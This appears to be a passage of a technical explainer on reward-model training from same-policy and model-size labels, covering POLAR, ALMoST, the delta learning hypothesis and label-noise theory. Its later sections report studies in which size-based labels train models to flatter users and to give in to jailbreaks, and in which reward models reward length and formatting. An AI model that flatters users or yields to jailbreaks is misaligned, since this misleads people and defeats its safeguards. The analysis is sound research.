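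- **The comparison.** The derived reward compares the target with the policy where reinforcement learning starts, which is why ideal training ends exactly at the target. Pre-training compares the target with other members of the pool, which may not include the starting policy.
- **The sign.** A divergence grows as policies move apart, while POLAR's score is supposed to fall. The paper defines the difference between two policies as the average score and then says that a smaller difference earns a larger reward.

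The loss may still be a good one, but we have to work out what it rewards from the loss itself, because the derivation doesn't show this.

### The ideal score

Suppose the reward model has correctly identified policy A as the source of the reference for an opening x. The winning candidate is then a new sample from A, and the losing candidate comes from a policy drawn at random from the rest of the pool. Let m(y) be the average probability that those other policies give to answer y.

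Now take two candidates, y and z, without being told which is the winner. Either A wrote y and another policy wrote z, with probability proportional to A(y)m(z), or the reverse, with probability proportional to A(z)m(y). The chance that y is the winner is therefore

$$\frac{A(y)\,m(z)}{A(y)\,m(z)+A(z)\,m(y)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A(y)}{m(y)}-\log\frac{A(z)}{m(z)}\right)$$

This has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when

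$$r(x,\text{reference},y)=\log\frac{A(y\mid x)}{m(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

The ideal score is therefore the log ratio of an answer's density under the reference's author to its density under the rest of the pool. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives the equivalent result for pairs in which an expert's answer always beats one from a fixed policy. In POLAR, the numerator changes with the reference's author.

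An ideal recogniser would use the reference to identify the policy that wrote it, not to check whether another response is correct. Once that policy is known, the content of the reference no longer matters. This supports Dou and colleagues' claim that POLAR measures consistency between policies, whereas an embedding model measures similarity between texts.

A real model has to guess the author from a single text, though, and similarity is a good clue. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that two answers from the same chat model scored 0.660 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.499 for answers from different models. A reward model could therefore do well in pre-training by rewarding similarity to the reference. That may be why POLAR, before fine-tuning, did about as well on preference tests as an off-the-shelf similarity measure.

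The formula also adds nothing to a candidate's score for anything that all the policies do equally often, however good it is. Suppose we ask a pool of three policies for the capital of Australia, and each answers Canberra 60% of the time. A's most common mistake is Sydney, B's is Melbourne and C's is Perth. Each policy makes its most common mistake 30% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Suppose too that the wording of the reference shows that A wrote it. Then naming Canberra adds log(0.6/0.6) = 0 to a candidate's score, and naming Sydney adds log(0.3/0.05) = 1.79. The wrong answer scores higher because it is more typical of A, even if the answer in the reference is Canberra.

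Averaged over references from all three policies, Canberra still scores 0 and each wrong city scores −0.24, so the ideal score slightly favours answers on which the policies agree. This is the closest that same-policy labels come to favouring particular answers on their own. It would help when the policies agree on the truth, but it would equally favour a mistake they all shared.

### Bullets against correctness

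Now take a pool of two policies. Policy A is correct 80% of the time and uses bullet points in 90% of its answers. Policy B is correct 60% of the time and uses bullet points in 10%. If format and correctness are independent, and the policies are otherwise alike, the ideal scores are:

| Kind of answer | Share of A's answers | Share of B's answers | Score, reference from A | Score, reference from B |
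| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, bullet points | 0.72 | 0.06 | +2.48 | −2.48 |
| Wrong, bullet points | 0.18 | 0.04 | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Correct, plain prose | 0.08 | 0.54 | −1.91 | +1.91 |
| Wrong, plain prose | 0.02 | 0.36 | −2.89 | +2.89 |

When the reference comes from A, bullet points add 4.39 points to an answer's score and correctness adds 0.98. A wrong answer with bullet points therefore scores 3.41 points higher than a correct one in plain prose, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 97% that A wrote it. This prediction is accurate, because A wrote the answer with bullet points in 97% of the pairs where one policy wrote a wrong answer with bullet points and the other wrote a correct one in prose.

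With a reference from B, all the signs reverse, and a wrong answer in plain prose gets the top score because B makes more mistakes. The two scores in each row add up to zero, so the training objective favors neither direction. But format counts about four and a half times as much as correctness in both columns.

So far we have assumed that the model can identify who wrote the reference. Suppose instead that it can use only format and correctness, and that A writes a correct reference in plain prose. B writes such answers far more often, so the best guess is that B wrote this one, with 87% probability. B also makes more mistakes than A. If both candidates are in plain prose and one is wrong, the best prediction is that the wrong one is the match, with 67% probability, so the model prefers the wrong answer even though the reference is correct.

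The weights depend on which policies are in the pool. Suppose B is replaced with policy C, which uses bullet points in 85% of its answers and is correct only 30% of the time. With a reference from A, correctness is then worth 2.23 points and bullet points 0.46, so a correct answer in prose scores +0.58 and a wrong one with bullet points scores −1.20. The ranking has reversed, although A's answers, the labelling rule and the loss are unchanged. If the pool contains both B and C, the wrong answer with bullet points scores higher again, by 0.73. POLAR's developers chose their pool for variety, which probably helps the model recognise unfamiliar policies but doesn't ensure that the most important differences get the largest weights.

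Wiliński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish answers by GPT-5.1, the expert, from those of a small Qwen model they wanted to improve. The classifier used only eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. It gave length a positive weight. When they trained the Qwen model to raise its classifier score, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert's answers averaged 532. Retraining the classifier as the model changed kept the average near 648 tokens.

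Wiliński and colleagues also tested whether recognising the expert's answers helps to pick the best of several answers from one model. This is closer to what a reward model does in reinforcement learning, where all the candidates come from the policy being trained. The classifier scored the expert's answer above the other model's 83% of the time for answers meant for adults and 91% for answers meant for children. But when it chose the best of 16 answers from the same model, a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children, excluding ties. They suggest that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

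### What separates real models

Bullet points are a convenient example, but which differences would count most in a pool of real language models? Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a text, with 10,000 training examples per model. They did this for five well-known chat services, for four smaller open models trained to follow instructions, and for the base versions of those four. To find out what gave the models away, they removed different kinds of information from the texts and trained the classifiers again:

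| Text given to the classifier | Five chat services | Four instruction-trained models | Four base models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, in order | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
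| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Vocabulary alone is usually enough to identify which model wrote a text. ChatGPT favours words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favours "according to" and "based on". Asking the instruction-trained models for plain text lowered identification accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Formatting helps a lot in identifying which chat model wrote a text, but it helps little with base models, which mostly write plain text. Since base models wrote nearly all of POLAR's pre-training text, bullet points probably don't matter much in that data, and vocabulary probably matters a great deal. The models also differ in content, since the model that wrote a text is still partly recognisable after another model summarises it.

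Sun and colleagues didn't measure how well correctness separates the models. For the base models they often couldn't have, because the texts were continuations of web pages, and there is usually no correct way to continue a blog post. Most of POLAR's pre-training examples are of this kind too. Correctness can affect the labels only where an answer can be right or wrong and the policies differ in how often they get it right.

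Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 59.8%. Training data also has a large effect. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. So POLAR learns partly to recognise which texts each developer chose to train on.

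Style can distinguish models even on questions with definite answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Simple features such as bold type and hash marks were enough to tell the models in a pair apart, and length was another easy shortcut for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. The paper links these shortcuts to worse results when developers use such pairs as preference data, but it doesn't establish that the shortcuts caused those results. Establishing that would require changing the style features during training.

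Reward models trained on ordinary preference labels pick up shortcuts too. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), the scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. But when annotators care about correctness, their labels can help correct a heavy weight on length, because the loss pushes that weight down every time an annotator prefers a short correct answer to a long wrong one. Same-policy labels offer no such correction, because if length is the best clue to which policy wrote an answer, a heavy weight on length is the right solution to the task.

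### Can people supply the direction later?

Dou and colleagues can reply that their pre-training is meant to be neutral, since the human rankings and reference answers come afterwards. A neutral start is also practical, because the same pre-trained model can serve one developer who wants terse answers and another who wants long ones.

The theory of learning from pairs supports this reply on direction. Once a classifier has separated two classes, a few labelled examples are enough to show which is which. Suppose its boundary has 10% error and a person labels five examples. If we name the classes by majority vote, we swap the names less than 1% of the time. *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* shows that this risk falls exponentially as the number of labelled examples grows.

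However, in that theory the classes are the ones we care about, and only their names are missing. In POLAR the classes are authors, and each class contains both good and bad answers. With the pool of A and B, a person could set the direction of the score with a single statement, "A is better", which would be true because A is correct more often. The score would still rank a wrong answer with bullet points above a correct one in prose.

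A preference test might not reveal the problem. Such a test might pair one answer from each policy and keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. With a reference from A, the ideal score ranks the correct answer first in 77% of these pairs, because A, which tends to use bullet points, is also correct more often.

Human rankings therefore have to change the weights as well as supply the direction. The most useful rankings for changing the weights are those where style and quality conflict, such as a correct answer in prose ranked above a wrong one with bullet points. In the example, about one in ten pairs with an answer from each policy has such a conflict. With real models, style and quality can conflict in many more ways, and 150,000 rankings may cover some of them well and others hardly at all.

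The "strawberry" scores suggest that the finished POLAR gives correctness real weight, though style still counts for a lot. Dou and colleagues don't report the scores from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the human rankings contributed.

To tell many policies apart, a reward model has to detect many kinds of difference between texts during pre-training. Fine-tuning can then change whether each difference raises or lowers the reward, and by how much. This would explain why pre-training improved POLAR's reinforcement-learning results even when the human rankings stayed the same. But pre-training gives the model no reason to learn differences that don't help it tell the policies apart. If every policy in the pool gives the same wrong date for a battle equally often, the model can't learn to prefer the right date from the same-policy labels. It would have to get that preference from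 its backbone, the human rankings or the reference answers.

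## Assuming that the larger model gives the better answer

Same-policy labels don't show which of two policies is better. To add that information without hiring annotators, a developer can rank the policies in advance and have a program apply the ranking to every pair. The resulting *ranked-source label* marks an answer as better because of where it came from. The preferred source is usually the larger of two language models.

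This adds the missing direction. If Ann thinks larger models answer better and Ben thinks smaller ones do, their programs will produce files with every label reversed. The weighting still comes from the models, though. When the larger model writes every winner and the smaller one every loser, the ideal score is again a log ratio:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

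The larger model's bad habits can therefore raise the score along with its correct answers.

### ALMoST

In 2023, most open chat models had learned from human demonstrations or from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, tried to avoid both. They assumed that a model gives better answers when it is larger, when its prompt contains more example conversations, and when those examples are better. The first two assumptions came from researchers at Anthropic, who had reported in 2021 that people somewhat preferred the answers of larger models and of models with longer prompts. Those two assumptions therefore rested on human judgements, even though nobody judged the new pairs of answers.

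Kim and colleagues used LLaMA models, which had no chat training, and ranked five set-ups from best to worst:

1. 30 billion parameters, three "Faithful" example conversations
2. 30 billion parameters, five standard examples
3. 13 billion parameters, three standard examples
4. 7 billion parameters, three standard examples
5. 7 billion parameters, one standard example

Each set-up answered about 10,000 questions. The five answers to each question make ten pairs, so there were roughly 100,000 possible comparisons, of which 13,687 remained after filtering. Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward model on those and used it to train a chat model, ALMoST. In a small human evaluation, ALMoST beat Alpaca, a model trained on OpenAI outputs, 55% of the time.

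The standard examples came from 14 conversations that the Anthropic researchers had written. The prompt describes an assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". Kim and colleagues wrote the three Faithful conversations by revising standard ones to make the answers longer and better formatted. In one standard conversation, a user asks whether adding salt matters when making spaghetti, and the assistant asks what the user means. In the revision, the assistant replies with a numbered list of reasons.

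These revisions mattered more than model size. GPT-4 compared each set-up with Alpaca 160 times. The 7-billion-parameter model with Faithful examples won 52 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter model with five standard examples won 39. Much of what the reward model learned to prefer was therefore its developers' idea of a good answer.

The filters added further judgements. One removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know", along with many pairs in which the preferred answer was short. The other kept a pair only if the label agreed with a second reward model, trained on Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers. With both filters, the final reward model matched human choices on a test of helpfulness 65.2% of the time. Without the first filter, it matched them 55.5% of the time, less than always picking the longer answer (59.4%). The Stack Exchange model alone scored 63.7%.

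One published example shows how the ranking can go wrong. When asked about the most common language in South America, the top-ranked set-up answers that 410 million people there speak Spanish, adds 17.7 million Brazilians, and gets 537 million. The sum is wrong, and the total exceeds the continent's population. The rule still ranks this answer above the 13-billion-parameter model's "Spanish is the most common language in South America."

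### The delta learning hypothesis

ALMoST's developers wanted good answers at the top of the ranking. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the winning answers needn't be good, provided that they are better than the losing ones. Let μ(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, by whatever standard the developer chooses. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with a winner of higher quality than the loser, for which two things hold:

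- **Low absolute quality.** The winner is no better than what the model in training can already produce, so training the model to imitate it does harm or at best nothing.
- **Gain beyond the winner.** Training the model to prefer the winner to the loser makes it better than the winner.

The hypothesis says only that such pairs exist. That model size is a good way to find them is a separate claim.

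Geng and colleagues first tested the idea with a standard of quality that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that wrote 5.9 headings on average:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
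| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the difference between the answers caused the change.

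They repeated the control with ordinary answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the pairs reversed, the average fell to 63.2. The direction of these changes fits the hypothesis, but the changes are small.

The main experiment used the recipe for Tülu 3, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. In that recipe, strong models of up to 72 billion parameters write the answers and GPT-4o grades them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the answers with new pairs. In each pair, they treated the answer from Qwen2.5-3B as better than the one from Qwen2.5-1.5B, without grading either. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B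 (57.5). Training on the new pairs raised its average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. More than a third of the gain came from AlpacaEval, but scores on maths and truthfulness also rose by more than ten points.

These experiments use the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, so they test the labels but not a reward model trained on them. A reward model would learn from the same preferences but could make its own mistakes on answers unlike those in the data.

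Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results improved as the gap in quality, graded by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, grew to about half a point, and then the benefit levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse. In these, answers from the 72-billion-parameter model were preferred to answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect the model was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

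### How a student can overtake both teachers

The formula for the ideal policy helps to explain why weak pairs can improve a strong model. If we put the score above into it, the trained policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student, π₀, moves in the direction that the larger model differs from the smaller one, and it keeps moving after it reaches the larger model. Suppose the larger model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the smaller one 60% and the student 80%. With β = 1, the weight on correct answers becomes 0.8 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.93 and the weight on wrong ones 0.2 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.15. After normalization, the student is right 86% of the time.

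The student picks up bad habits in the same way. If the larger model flatters the user in 30% of its answers, the smaller one in 20% and the student in 10%, training raises the student's rate to 16%, even though the student started out flattering less than either teacher.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. Each classifier is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and so is the truth. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. The student moves along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. It starts to improve exactly when

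$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

Here α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, respectively. Each e is a classifier's error, the part of its direction unrelated to the truth. The left side is the useful signal. The right side measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's existing errors.

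If the teachers' errors point in random directions, they almost never line up with the student's in a high-dimensional space. Geng and colleagues calculate that when the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The proof assumes that the inputs follow a symmetrical bell-shaped distribution, that a flat boundary classifies all of them correctly, that the developer knows which teacher is stronger, and that training stops before the teachers' errors build up. The assumption that errors are random is the least realistic one for language models, which learn from much the same web pages. Errors that both teachers make equally often cancel out, but errors that the stronger teacher makes more often and the student also makes are dangerous. In the example above, the left side is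 only 0.096. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, a correlation of 0.16 between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors is enough to make training harmful at first.

The theorem also uses a single standard of correctness, so it doesn't cover a larger model that is better by one standard and worse by another.

### Results from other laboratories

Serious training recipes now include pairs ranked by model size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of 200,000 prompts used to train the reasoning version of the Allen Institute's next model. Each prompt has a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers made it worse, but training it to favor them over the rejected ones raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average on ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. The advantage persisted after reinforcement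 learning, when the average was 74.1, compared with 71.9 for a run that skipped the preference stage.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the method also works for mathematical reasoning. Pairs from a 7- and a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. They then took answers from a single model and varied whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. All four combinations improved on the starting score of about 71.1%, even when a wrong answer was preferred to a right one. The results ranged only from 71.9% to 73.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Alternatively, part of the gain may not depend on the labels, which a run with random labels would test.

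The most negative results are in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points when trained on answers that many models wrote and a language model judged. It lost 0.14 points on average when a single larger and a single smaller model wrote the answers to the same prompts. The paper attributes this to the stylistic shortcuts described earlier, which every example from a fixed pair reinforces. If the larger model uses bold type in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a program that looks only at bold type can get 80% of the labels right. For one Gemma pair, the larger model's answer was longer 87% of the time. Using nine models as sources improved the average result for three of the four models tested, but the gains were well below those from judged data.

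It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues got so much better results, since the two papers used different students, prompts and pairs. Length may be part of the reason. In their best pairing without large models, the winners were slightly shorter on average, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

### Is the larger model better on average?

A labelling rule relies on a claim about quality instead of a person's judgement. We can call this claim its *stand-in assumption*. For size labels, the assumption is that the larger model's answers are better on average, on the tasks the developer measures, and in ways the trained model should reproduce. Any one of these parts can be false even if the other two are true.

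Within one family of models, it is usually safe to assume that the larger model gives the better answer. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best data, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave a slightly lower average than training on the size-based labels (62.9 against 63.4). Whether the remaining fifth of the size-based labels does harm depends on whether their errors are random or systematic.

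The rule is unreliable across model families. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that Gemma2-2B clearly outperforms Qwen1.5-4B, which has twice as many parameters. Mixing families therefore required ranking the models by benchmark scores, so the choice of benchmarks determined which answers counted as better.

Even within a family, the larger model can be worse at a particular task. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 14.1 on DROP, a reading test, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version scores 25.3. Yet after training on that pair, the student's DROP score went from 61.2 to 61.8. Evidently, when the larger model does worse on a benchmark, training on the pair doesn't always make the student worse at it.

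### Better on which tasks?

None of the 11 benchmarks in the main experiment measures safety, so a high average can hide a loss of it. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests separately. Three of them measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On average, the Tülu starting model resisted 90.1% of these:

| Training pairs | Smaller model's resistance | Larger model's resistance | Tülu after training |
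| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 71.1 | 57.6 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 74.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.8 | 71.1 | 89.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 79.1 |

The pair that matched Tülu 3 on the main benchmarks is the one whose larger model is easier to jailbreak, and it caused the largest loss of jailbreak resistance. Geng and colleagues suspect the student learned this weakness from the preference pairs. That probably explains only part of the loss, since the Llama pair and GPT-4o's judgements also lowered resistance. Geng and colleagues suggest the prompts, which all four datasets share, are partly responsible.

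Results for the Olmo models are mixed as well. According to *Olmo 3*, the overall safety score of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 65.8 to 67.7 in the preference stage, while the 32-billion-parameter chat model's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. The chat model's data also included pairs judged by a language model, so we can't attribute the fall to the labels based on model size.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, once looked like a clear case of larger models behaving worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Newer tests don't show a consistent trend. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models held their position longer when users kept disagreeing. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*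 (2026), which tested how playing an agreeable character affects 13 models, found no clear relation with size.

The results may differ partly because the tests measure different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that every base model it tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model that had further training. Labels that favour the larger model's answer could therefore discourage one kind of sycophancy and encourage the other.

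*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy before and after the preference stage of three open models. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, sycophancy rose by 2.2 to 4.0 points on all three tests. In Tülu 3, which used GPT-4o labels, it rose by 7.2 points on one test and fell on the other two. In SmolLM3, it didn't rise on any test. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3 as an earlier case of pairing stronger with weaker models, so this result doesn't fit the idea that size labels encourage sycophancy, though the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 results would. Yang and colleagues also found that most of the sycophancy was there before the preference stage. Isolating the effect of size labels would require training the same model on the same answers with and without them.

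A larger model might also persuade people without being more accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and concluded that persuasive power is likely to come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. Where those two methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. So persuasion is a weak objection to labels based on model size, but a stronger one to ranking models by how they were prompted or fine-tuned, as ALMoST did in part.

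### Should the student go further in the same direction?

Even a real improvement can be harmful if the student takes it too far. Three headings may well be better than two, but 81 would be too many. Among the differences Geng and colleagues noticed, their 3-billion-parameter model gave more correct answers, more detail, and more written-out reasoning before a short answer than their 1.5-billion-parameter model. A student can easily give too much detail, although it can't give too many correct answers.

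The size label treats all these differences alike. In the earlier example, training to the theoretical optimum with β = 0.1 would make the student right 99.7% of the time, but it would also make it flatter the user in 96% of its answers. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, and the stopping point is another decision that can't be made from the labels. The Olmo 3 developers found that stopping early was important, and they chose when to stop from benchmark scores and from reading the model's answers themselves, in what they call "vibe-tests".

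## When wrong labels average out and when they do not

*Label noise* is a mismatch between the label in the data and the label that a correct judgement would give. If GPT-4o was right whenever it disagreed with the size rule, about a fifth of the size labels that Geng and colleagues used were noise. A reward model can learn the right ranking even from labels with twice as many errors, provided that the errors are random. But if the errors follow a pattern that the model can detect, it learns the pattern too, and more data makes it learn the pattern better.

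### Random flips

Suppose that careful judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that a faulty program then flips each label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. The share of labels in A's favour becomes

$$\bar p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If e is below one half, A keeps its majority. The two answers about the wine stain had scores 1.5 apart, which corresponds to p = 0.82. If the program flips 40% of the labels, p falls to 0.56 and the score difference that best fits the labels falls from 1.5 to 0.26, but A still ranks first.

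The cost is extra data. Flipping shrinks A's lead over one half by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks roughly as 1/√n. To see the smaller lead as clearly as before, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels:

| Share of labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
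| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times |

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied randomly flipped labels in problems where a fixed rule determines every true label. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues summarise later work as showing that training on the noisy data as it is usually suffices, and that only the amount of data needed changes.

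Collecting enough extra labels to average out random errors costs little when a program produces them. At the prices Lambert gives, 25 verdicts from a language model cost less than one human comparison, and a rule based on model size needs no verdicts. If the errors in ranked-source labels were random, they would be only a weak objection to the method.

### When the flip rate depends on the answers

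Errors are rarely spread so evenly. A labelling rule may be almost always right about arithmetic but little better than a coin toss about poetry. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets each example have its own flip rate, extending results that Natarajan and others proved in 2013 for constant rates. If every example's rate is below one half, the best classifier is the same as with clean labels. The guarantee weakens as the worst flip rate rises, regardless of the average. If the worst rate is 40%, a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most five times its excess error on the noisy ones.

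This result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as which of two answers is better, but not the ranking of many answers by score. Suppose that answer A beats answer C 90% of the time and answer B beats C 70% of the time, so A should score highest. If the program flips 40% of the labels for A against C and none for B against C, A appears to beat C only 58% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss then puts A 0.32 above C and B 0.85 above C. Unless the data also compare A with B directly, the reward model ranks B first, even though both flip rates are below one half. Menon and colleagues show that labels with mistakes can still give the correct ranking under stronger conditions, chiefly that mistakes are most common where the right answer is least clear.

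Wrong labels are a more serious problem when the flip rate exceeds one half for some recognisable kind of prompt. Jailbreaks are an example. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B resisted 57.6% of them, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted 71.1%. When only one of the two models resists a jailbreak, it is usually the smaller one, but the size rule always prefers the larger model's answer. Most of the labels for these cases are therefore wrong, and the share is 64% if the two models' successes are independent. These labels train the reward model to prefer giving in to a jailbreak over refusing. The size rule can still agree with GPT-4o on most pairs, because jailbreaks make up few of the prompts in an ordinary dataset.

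### Two policies as two mixtures

We can also describe the errors as impure samples instead of flipped labels. Blanchard and colleagues wanted a classifier that tells neutrons from gamma rays in detectors for nuclear material, which register both as electrical pulses. No laboratory can collect pure samples to train it on, because fission produces both kinds of particle and background radiation gets into every measurement. A laboratory can collect one set of pulses that are nearly all gamma rays and another in which perhaps half are neutrons.

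A classifier trained to tell these two sets apart also learns to rank pulses by how likely they are to come from neutrons. This works because gamma rays leave the same kind of pulse in both sets, so only neutrons distinguish the sets.

Ranked-source labels have the same structure. Let a be the share of the preferred source's answers that are bad, and b the share of the other source's answers that are good. The preferred source might be the larger of two models. Assume that good answers from both sources look alike, and that bad ones do too. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if a + b is below 1, the density ratio of the two mixtures ranks items in the same order as the density ratio of the two pure classes. The ideal score for size labels is the log ratio of the larger model's density to the smaller one's. In this best case for ranked-source labels, that score would rank answers by how characteristic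 they are of good answers.

If a + b exceeds 1, the preferred source is the worse one and the whole ranking reverses. This can't be detected from the data, because they fit equally well after swapping the names "good" and "bad".

### How well can a perfect judge do?

A common measure of a scoring rule is its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Call that probability T, the true AUC. A developer with only ranked-source labels can't measure it. She can measure the *observed* AUC, the probability that an answer from the preferred source outscores an answer from the other source. Drawing one answer from each gives four cases:

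| Preferred source's answer | Other source's answer | Share of pairs | Chance that the preferred source's answer scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Bad | (1 − a)(1 − b) | T |
| Bad | Good | ab | 1 − T |
| Good | Good | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Bad | Bad | a(1 − b) | ½ |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that answers of equal quality look alike whichever source they come from. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

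$$\text{observed AUC}=(1-a-b)\,T+\frac{a+b}{2}$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a more general version. Since a and b don't depend on the reward model, whatever raises the observed AUC also raises the true one. The developer needn't know a or b, which the data don't determine without further assumptions. Other goals require more information. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the developer can minimise the plain rate of wrong classifications if they know both shares and the share of good items in the test data.

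The formula holds exactly for the AUC, but training uses a smoother loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the equivalence also holds exactly for *symmetric* losses, where the loss on a pair plus the loss on the same pair with its label reversed is always the same number. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't symmetric. Its two losses add up to 1.39 when the answers have equal scores and 3.10 when the scores are 3 points apart. Pairs of equally good answers, which carry no information about quality, therefore pull the scores together. This doesn't change the ranking if the model is flexible enough, but a limited model may learn a different ranking.

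If 70% of the larger model's answers and 50% of the smaller model's answers are good, then a = 0.3 and b = 0.5. A perfect judge of quality, with T = 1, then has an observed AUC of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60, so the signal is weak but usable. The error bound in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) grows as 1/(1 − a − b), which is 5 here. If error falls as 1/√n, the developer needs 25 times as much data as with clean labels, the same as if 40% of the labels were flipped at random.

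### A bullet detector beats the perfect judge

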